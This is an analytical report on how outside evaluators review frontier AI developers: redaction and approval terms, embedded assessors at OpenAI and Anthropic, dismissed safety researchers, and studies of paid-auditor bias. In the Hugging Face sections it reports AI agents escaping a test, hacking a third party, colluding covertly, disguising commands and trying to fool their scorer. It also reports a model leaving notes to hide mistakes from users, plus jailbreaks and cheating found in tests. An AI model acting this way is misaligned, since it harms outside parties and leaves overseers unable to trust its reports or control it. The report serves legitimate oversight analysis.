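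- The survey's wording told staff that it would help to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

METR (2026) writes in its executive summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It agreed because the model had by then been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research, and because METR had run its own tests. The March review had also relied on the model's uneventful weeks in public use.

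A body deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence. METR's objections suggest that it would at least have demanded more information from Anthropic before approving Opus 4.6, even though it later came to think the risk had been very low. Those objections were about how well Anthropic had supported its claims. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer has to judge the same thing, and METR could do it without knowing as much about the model as Anthropic's staff did.

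In November 2026 the disagreement extended to the conclusion of a threshold test. Anthropic's August report had covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the consultant Markus Brinsa, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

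METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public description was also accurate, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the company was to the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review, saying in a remark quoted by thezvi that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

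Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its own safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Who approved the write-ups

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. They require testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. They also make the outputs of unreleased models confidential, including those of individual unreleased versions. A tester who finds a problem in an early checkpoint that is never released therefore needs OpenAI's permission to describe it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

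OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

METR says these reviews did not change its conclusions, but they did remove context. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its work on GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, listed details and specific wording of that checklist among the passages cut from the public report. Readers knew that OpenAI had given assurances but could not fully examine them.

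The gpt-oss review lost a passage in the same way. METR had discussed its request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly addressed, and mentioned there how the published paper differed from an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential.

Anthropic had even broader rights over METR's reviews in the first half of 2026, since it could veto their publication, but it did not use the veto. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and in May Anthropic asked for no redactions. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout, that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

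By November METR had won the right to state whether redactions affected its findings, and it used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that the material was commercially sensitive, and that an account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder for others to check.

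His second argument is serious, and a reviewer might agree with it. Even so, everyone else depends on METR for evidence, and METR depends on what Anthropic shows it. Over these three years METR gained a good deal of control over its conclusions, but the developers kept control of the evidence that others would need to test those conclusions.

### What became of the findings

The table sorts the cases by what the public accounts show the developer did afterwards.

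| Outcome | Case | What the outsiders found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a decision | gpt-oss (METR, 2025) | Weaknesses in OpenAI's tests of misuse | Adopted 9 of 17 recommendations by its own count, then released the model |
| Changed a decision | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026) | Gaps in the argument that risk was very low | Revised the report, which removed eight of METR's objections |
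| Fixed, on the developer's word | Early Claude Opus 4 (Apollo, May 2025) | Deception serious enough to advise against any deployment | Said it had fixed the fault and released the finished model |
| Fixed, on the developer's word | GPT-5.5 (AISI, April 2026) | A universal jailbreak, after six hours | Changed the safeguards and released the model, though AISI could not verify the final version |
| No visible effect | GPT-4 (METR, 2023) | Little dangerous ability in early versions | Released a stronger version |
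| No visible effect | o3 (METR, April 2025) | Cheating, and only limited assurance from late tests | Published a summary and released the model |
| No visible effect | Frontier Risk Report (METR, May 2026) | Small rogue deployments were plausible | Let METR publish without company approval |
| No visible effect | GPT-6 Astra (AISI, September 2026) | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | Released the model with its strongest hacking abilities held back, for reasons AISI's figures don't settle |
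| No visible effect by early November | Anthropic's August report (METR, November 2026) | An early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Defended its redactions and promised its own analysis |

The decisions in the first group were about how to test a model and argue that it was safe. None of these cases shows a developer cancelling a release because of an outside finding, or delaying one until the tester had checked the fix. The May review of the staff survey would belong in the first group if Anthropic made the correction METR expected.

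The cases in the last group differ. GPT-4's testers found nothing alarming in the versions they had, so OpenAI had nothing to act on. METR did not take its o3 results as a sign of significant catastrophic risk, so the results gave OpenAI no clear reason to hold the model back. The Frontier Risk Report is harder to judge, because METR warned of a danger it expected to grow, but the companies had no launch to delay or report to revise.

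### Advice was all that anyone asked for

Some evaluators would reject the premise of such a table. METR said the GPT-4 tests were informal pilots, with no formal expectation that they would influence the release. Sato similarly thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the GPT-5 report before publication, since nobody had intended it as a robust form of oversight. It would be unfair to blame testers for failing to stop a company that had asked them only for advice.

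This argument is right as a defence of the evaluators, but it does less to excuse the developers, who have used the same tests to support their own safety claims. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and have shaped its deployment decisions. If so, it matters whether the assessors had the final model, enough time and the freedom to publish.

The testers' record also matters because some proposals in Congress would give bodies like these the power to delay or block a model. Their work as advisers is the nearest available evidence of how they would use that power. They have been more willing to reach adverse judgements than theories of capture would suggest. Apollo, AISI and METR all depend on developers' cooperation for early access, but Apollo advised against deployment, AISI reported that it had broken the safeguards of a model about to go on sale, and METR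 told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate.

However, none of them had to stand by that judgement against a developer that could lose a launch because of it. An adviser's bad news causes the company some embarrassment, but a veto could cost it months of revenue, so a reviewer with a veto would face more pressure. The reviewer might also see different evidence. A law could compel the developer to hand over the final version, which AISI lacked. But a developer that now answers two dozen questions in a shared chat channel might answer a regulator through its lawyers, much as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model withholds information from a boss who overrules subordinates.

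### The cases that nobody published

These cases are also a selected sample, because many of them became public with the developer's consent, and the exceptions are recent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without permission. The list has no report on a Google, Meta or xAI model.

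Outsiders cannot count the tests that a developer declined to allow, or those it allowed but kept confidential. For example, companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report exercise without public notice. Four completed it, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started.

The missing cases could make the published record look too good or too bad. Developers may have refused permission to publish findings they disliked, which would hide the worst disputes. Successes may also be missing, because a developer that fixed a fault as soon as a tester reported it might have had no reason to mention the exchange. OpenAI's list of the recommendations it adopted for gpt-oss is unusual, and without it METR's influence on those tests would have been almost invisible. Estimating even roughly how often developers act on outside findings would require a list of tests drawn up before anyone knew the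 results.

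## Reviewers placed inside the companies in 2026

Most reviewers in the published cases worked remotely, using only the models and documents the developer sent them. In the second half of 2026, developers began admitting a few embedded assessors, who work temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems. The case with the most public documentation began with a security breach.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into the AI model host Hugging Face. OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR to assess how the models had behaved.

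### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the reviewers worked as well as what they found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July. They reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

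OpenAI fixed the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed. METR had just published its own list of questions for such inquiries, and the agreement left out three of them:

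- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The team's remit also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's own investigation. OpenAI had said at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both facts fell outside the inquiry. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it concerns a question outside the team's remit.

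The team had plenty of evidence within its limits. OpenAI gave it about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Reviewers who depend on a developer to select their evidence can seldom check the selection this way.

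The team couldn't query the research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had cut off access to the model after the attack, even for its own researchers. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for each dataset. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The agents also had chances to tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts they had made one command look like another, though the team found only small, obvious tests of the trick. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had administrator rights over the system that held them. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Reviewers usually depend on the developer for evidence, but here both relied on records that the models under investigation might have edited.

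### What the team added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored, whereas The Decoder had reported that the aim was to steal the solutions. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a code, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets in the test. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, so they already had the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI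 ran no such check, but the agents set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The new explanation makes the episode more worrying, because besides stealing test answers, the agents were studying how to falsify the record that people would use to judge them.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, while the outside team's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew partly on the team's work, and OpenAI's staff were still investigating throughout, so readers cannot tell which facts the team found first. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of the team's assignment. The team certainly added a detailed public account that the company had not written. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for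 the inquiry, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

### Models reading about models

There were more than a thousand transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model.

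The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight what mattered most. One missed a large amount of data in preparing an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second agent review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

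Wijk and colleagues say that in practice they had to defer substantially to these agents. They could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, although they caught no instance of it. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team thinks a sensible person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without the agents.

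The extra visits corrected at least one of the reviewers' mistakes. For most of the inquiry, they believed that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to many of the others. If they had left after the first two days, they would have misunderstood a central agent's role.

Thomas attributed the expertise gap to a lack of inside knowledge, and METR's Beth Barnes stressed the shortage of people. In this case, the tightest limit was the time available to read transcripts. OpenAI's own investigators presumably had the same transcripts to read, but they had more time.

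### Who shaped the report

OpenAI let the team broadly describe the inquiry's scope and terms, but could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 raw extracts in the public version, so the team paraphrased others and marked where it had done so. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those marked in the text.

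OpenAI's comments covered more than confidentiality, and the team changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The team explains in a footnote that it knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. It stands by its substantive claims. METR had made a similar admission about the Frontier Risk Report, but mostly about which facts to leave out. Changes to tone and emphasis are harder for readers to check, because nobody outside can compare the drafts.

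One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed only OpenAI, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested legally requiring companies to accept this after severe incidents.

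### From a pilot to two pledges

During that inquiry, METR and Redwood also tried a longer stay. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone from OpenAI accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

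OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected more openness in future.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, according to UA.News. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in giving such evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later compared what OpenAI delivered with Altman's phrase "employee-like access".

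"Employee access" is less specific than it sounds, because employees of the same company see very different things. An accountant at OpenAI has employee access but could not review a model with it.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic gave a clearer standard on 15 October. It based the access of the six METR researchers it admitted on that of its own risk assessors, and gave the researchers company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material, or details of the models' architecture with the researchers.

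Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's reasoning. Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models needs four things:

- enough expertise to analyse a model and to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned
- financial and operational independence from the company
- access that extends to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work
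- freedom to publish without prior restrictions

The first three match the needs for access, competence and independence that Stein and colleagues identified. But Anthropic's scheme doesn't give every evaluator the fourth. SecureBio, in the lowest of its three tiers, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. When Anthropic announced the scheme, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

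METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

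According to thezvi, the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration of the company's research. That analysis is directly relevant to how dangerous the trend is, so categories that look narrow in an agreement can still cover the material readers most need.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that reviewers with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that six people who also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. The Hugging Face inquiry supports his point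 about volume, since three people there had more text about a single incident than they could read.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each evaluation needed, assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. The first assessments would focus on alignment (whether models do as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use.

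| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and records; contacts approved by OpenAI; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
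| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience |

METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of how well OpenAI monitors its agents.

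The four are doing different jobs. Goodfire mostly provides a service to OpenAI's engineers, although it will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares this work to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Such work may make models safer, but it is not a check on OpenAI in the way that Apollo's or METR's might be.

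Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will test four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer. The claims are that OpenAI's training did not reward subversion, that strong tests designed to provoke it fail to do so, that models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff use them, and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if it led towards subversion. One report will cover the first claim and another the other three.

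Apollo's review of the first claim covers material that reviewers of finished models never see. Apollo has long wanted this access. In a post collected in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, it argues that tests of the final version cannot settle whether a model schemes, and that outsiders should study the checkpoints, the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has a reason to look because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

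Other clauses limit what Apollo can learn. It will see only part of the source code, and OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property. The project lasts four months, and The Geek reported that nobody had yet announced a start date. In a post of 1 October, linked from Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had called for "persistent, deep access" to verify the four claims. Four months is much longer than the 15 days METR had with o3, but it isn't persistent access, and a model that OpenAI starts to train in the fifth month will not have had the same scrutiny.

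### Approved contacts and attested statements

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

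There are decent reasons for the attestation rule. An engineer talking over lunch may be wrong or may know only some of the facts. A formal statement also commits the company, which can't later dismiss it as one person's opinion.

The invented case of Dr Osei, who reviewed a model that had once learned to switch off the software logging its actions, illustrates the drawback of Apollo's terms. If she worked under them and an engineer who was not on the approved list wrote to her about that checkpoint, she would have to bring in the company before they could discuss it properly, and the engineer might well drop the matter. If an approved engineer told her instead, she could look for the training records and, if she found them, report the episode as her own finding. If the company had withheld those records, she would need it to attest to an episode it might prefer not to publish. If it declined,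 her readers would learn that she had asked for a statement and not received one.

That is more than they learned in the original case, where the training summary left the episode out. But the main evidence is again the company's word, and talking to employees was supposed to give reviewers another source. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing." She thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to staff. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work.

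### What METR had asked for

A month before OpenAI's announcement, METR had published a proposal for what a reviewer of a developer's internal AI would need. METR divides the work into three assessments:

- Alignment asks what the developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- Control asks whether agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
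- The third asks how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

METR said that for its experiments, reviewers should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" has. This standard is more precise than either company's pledge because it ties access to the question being studied. Such access would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones.

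OpenAI's agreement with METR covers part of this. The alignment assessment is limited to the company's largest training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, repeat its experiments and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Assessing one run cannot establish whether a problem recurs across models, a question the Hugging Face inquiry also had to leave out. The planned monitoring assessment would fall under METR's second heading. OpenAI has announced nothing under the third, which METR examined at Anthropic.

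Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for checking key safety claims. This is a fair argument for a narrow scope, since a team with four months and one claim to test may get further than a team with unrestricted access. A narrow scope works best if the reviewers pick the claims, but these reviewers mostly chose within limits that OpenAI had agreed to or set.

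OpenAI also said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and, Mowshowitz notes, did not mention the September promise.

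The developers also fear that evaluators' staff could carry secrets to a rival, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the fear has some basis even if METR's staff are scrupulous. It may explain the locked-down computers of the July pilot, but it explains less well why assessors should have to tell the company when an employee approaches them.

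### Three dismissals

The rules about contact came after a dispute over contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an insinuation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that employees would now conclude that working closely with outsiders could get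 them fired.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that but did not say how.

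Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the three allegedly did. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former staff, but it could also use that silence to hide a pretext. By Mowshowitz's count, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but they had no more evidence than other outsiders.

In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect open dialogue between its researchers and others, and specify how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only an action that involved some sacrifice could persuade its staff.

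Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. The approved contacts address the letter in one respect, because employees on Apollo's list now know they are allowed to talk to Apollo, though other employees know that OpenAI will find out if they do.

The dismissals may affect embedded assessors whichever account is true. The nine researchers who spoke to the Hugging Face team in August did so before Korbak, OpenAI's main contact for that inquiry, lost his job. Their colleagues now know he was dismissed but don't know what he did wrong, if anything, and they could easily decide to tell assessors less.

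### Nearer the evidence and nearer the host

Working inside the companies narrowed the knowledge gap. The Hugging Face team could test whether OpenAI's selection of transcripts was complete, and could go back and correct its own misreading. METR's researchers at Anthropic changed their minds about the pace of AI progress. Reviewers who receive only a finished model and a summary can't do these things.

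The embedded reviewers also relied on the host company for more. In six days the Hugging Face team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, although METR took no payment. OpenAI supplied the model that did most of the reading, raised the limits on how fast the team could use it, and decided whether the team would come back. A remote tester who annoys a developer may lose early access to the next model, while an embedded reviewer may, halfway through the work, lose their desk, the data and the people who answer questions.

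Working among the engineers could also change how reviewers think, as Kwak described for bank regulators. These arrangements are too new for anyone to have measured this. The best evidence of any effect so far is the Hugging Face team's footnote, which concerns worry about future access more than a shared outlook. But METR had already begun working at Anthropic with deep access when it reached its most unwelcome conclusion about the company, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold.

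The written terms of a review may matter more than how close the reviewers are to the company. METR could publish that conclusion because Anthropic had no veto. Over the same months, evaluators won better terms for disclosing redactions. In the July pilot at OpenAI, they could not independently disclose them, but by November Apollo could explain to readers how redactions and refused attestations had affected its findings.

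All of these terms come from contracts with the companies, which can offer each assessor different terms. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI has done this. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms do differ between assessors. Apollo's two reports should give the first evidence of how the attestation rule works in practice, if they state how often OpenAI declined to confirm what its employees had said.

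## Studies of auditors paid by the firms they check

Nobody yet knows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms with embedded assessors affect what the assessors report. In other fields, researchers have compared paid reviewers' reports with what someone else found at the same site. The most thorough comparison comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The High Court, which created the scheme, tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors need relevant degrees, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor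 who files a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told them before the study began that audit reports were unreliable. A plant could pay as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

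The researchers worked with the regulator to change the terms for some plants in the state's two largest industrial regions. They drew lots among 633 plants, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 233 plants under new rules and 240 under the old ones, for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
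- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money themselves, so no plant paid into it.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

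Near the end, the college staff also rechecked a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust and soot from chimneys, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the rechecks put only 19% there. These auditors mostly reported numbers that would pass without attracting attention, whereas careless or unskilled auditors would have made errors in both directions.

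Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as legal under the old rules was 29 percentage points higher than the share found in the rechecks. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' dust readings falling just under the limit, against 14% in the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so differences in skill between firms can't explain the gap. A stricter test, which compared each firm's readings with the rechecks, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and its result could be due to chance.

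About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The estimate shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. The regulator's records suggest that honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

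Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without it. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep picking lenient ones. Auditors who earned more could keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody checked it.

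Gujarat is a poor guide to how dishonest AI reviewers are likely to be. Its auditors competed on price in a crowded market and hardly anyone read their reports, whereas AI evaluators publish under their own names in a small field where other specialists read their work closely. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market, where reputation counts for more, gives auditors better incentives, though they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

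### Bias that reviewers don't notice

The Gujarat auditors who made up pollution readings must have known they were doing so. But a reviewer can also favour a client while trying to be fair, and paying reviewers from a central fund might not prevent that.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

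Both groups were strict and the difference between them was modest, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client to please and nothing to gain. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the difference can't come from one group knowing more about accounting.

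Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with 112 members of the public in each. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and two agents, one advising the buyer and one advising the seller on the value of an invented company. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of professors.

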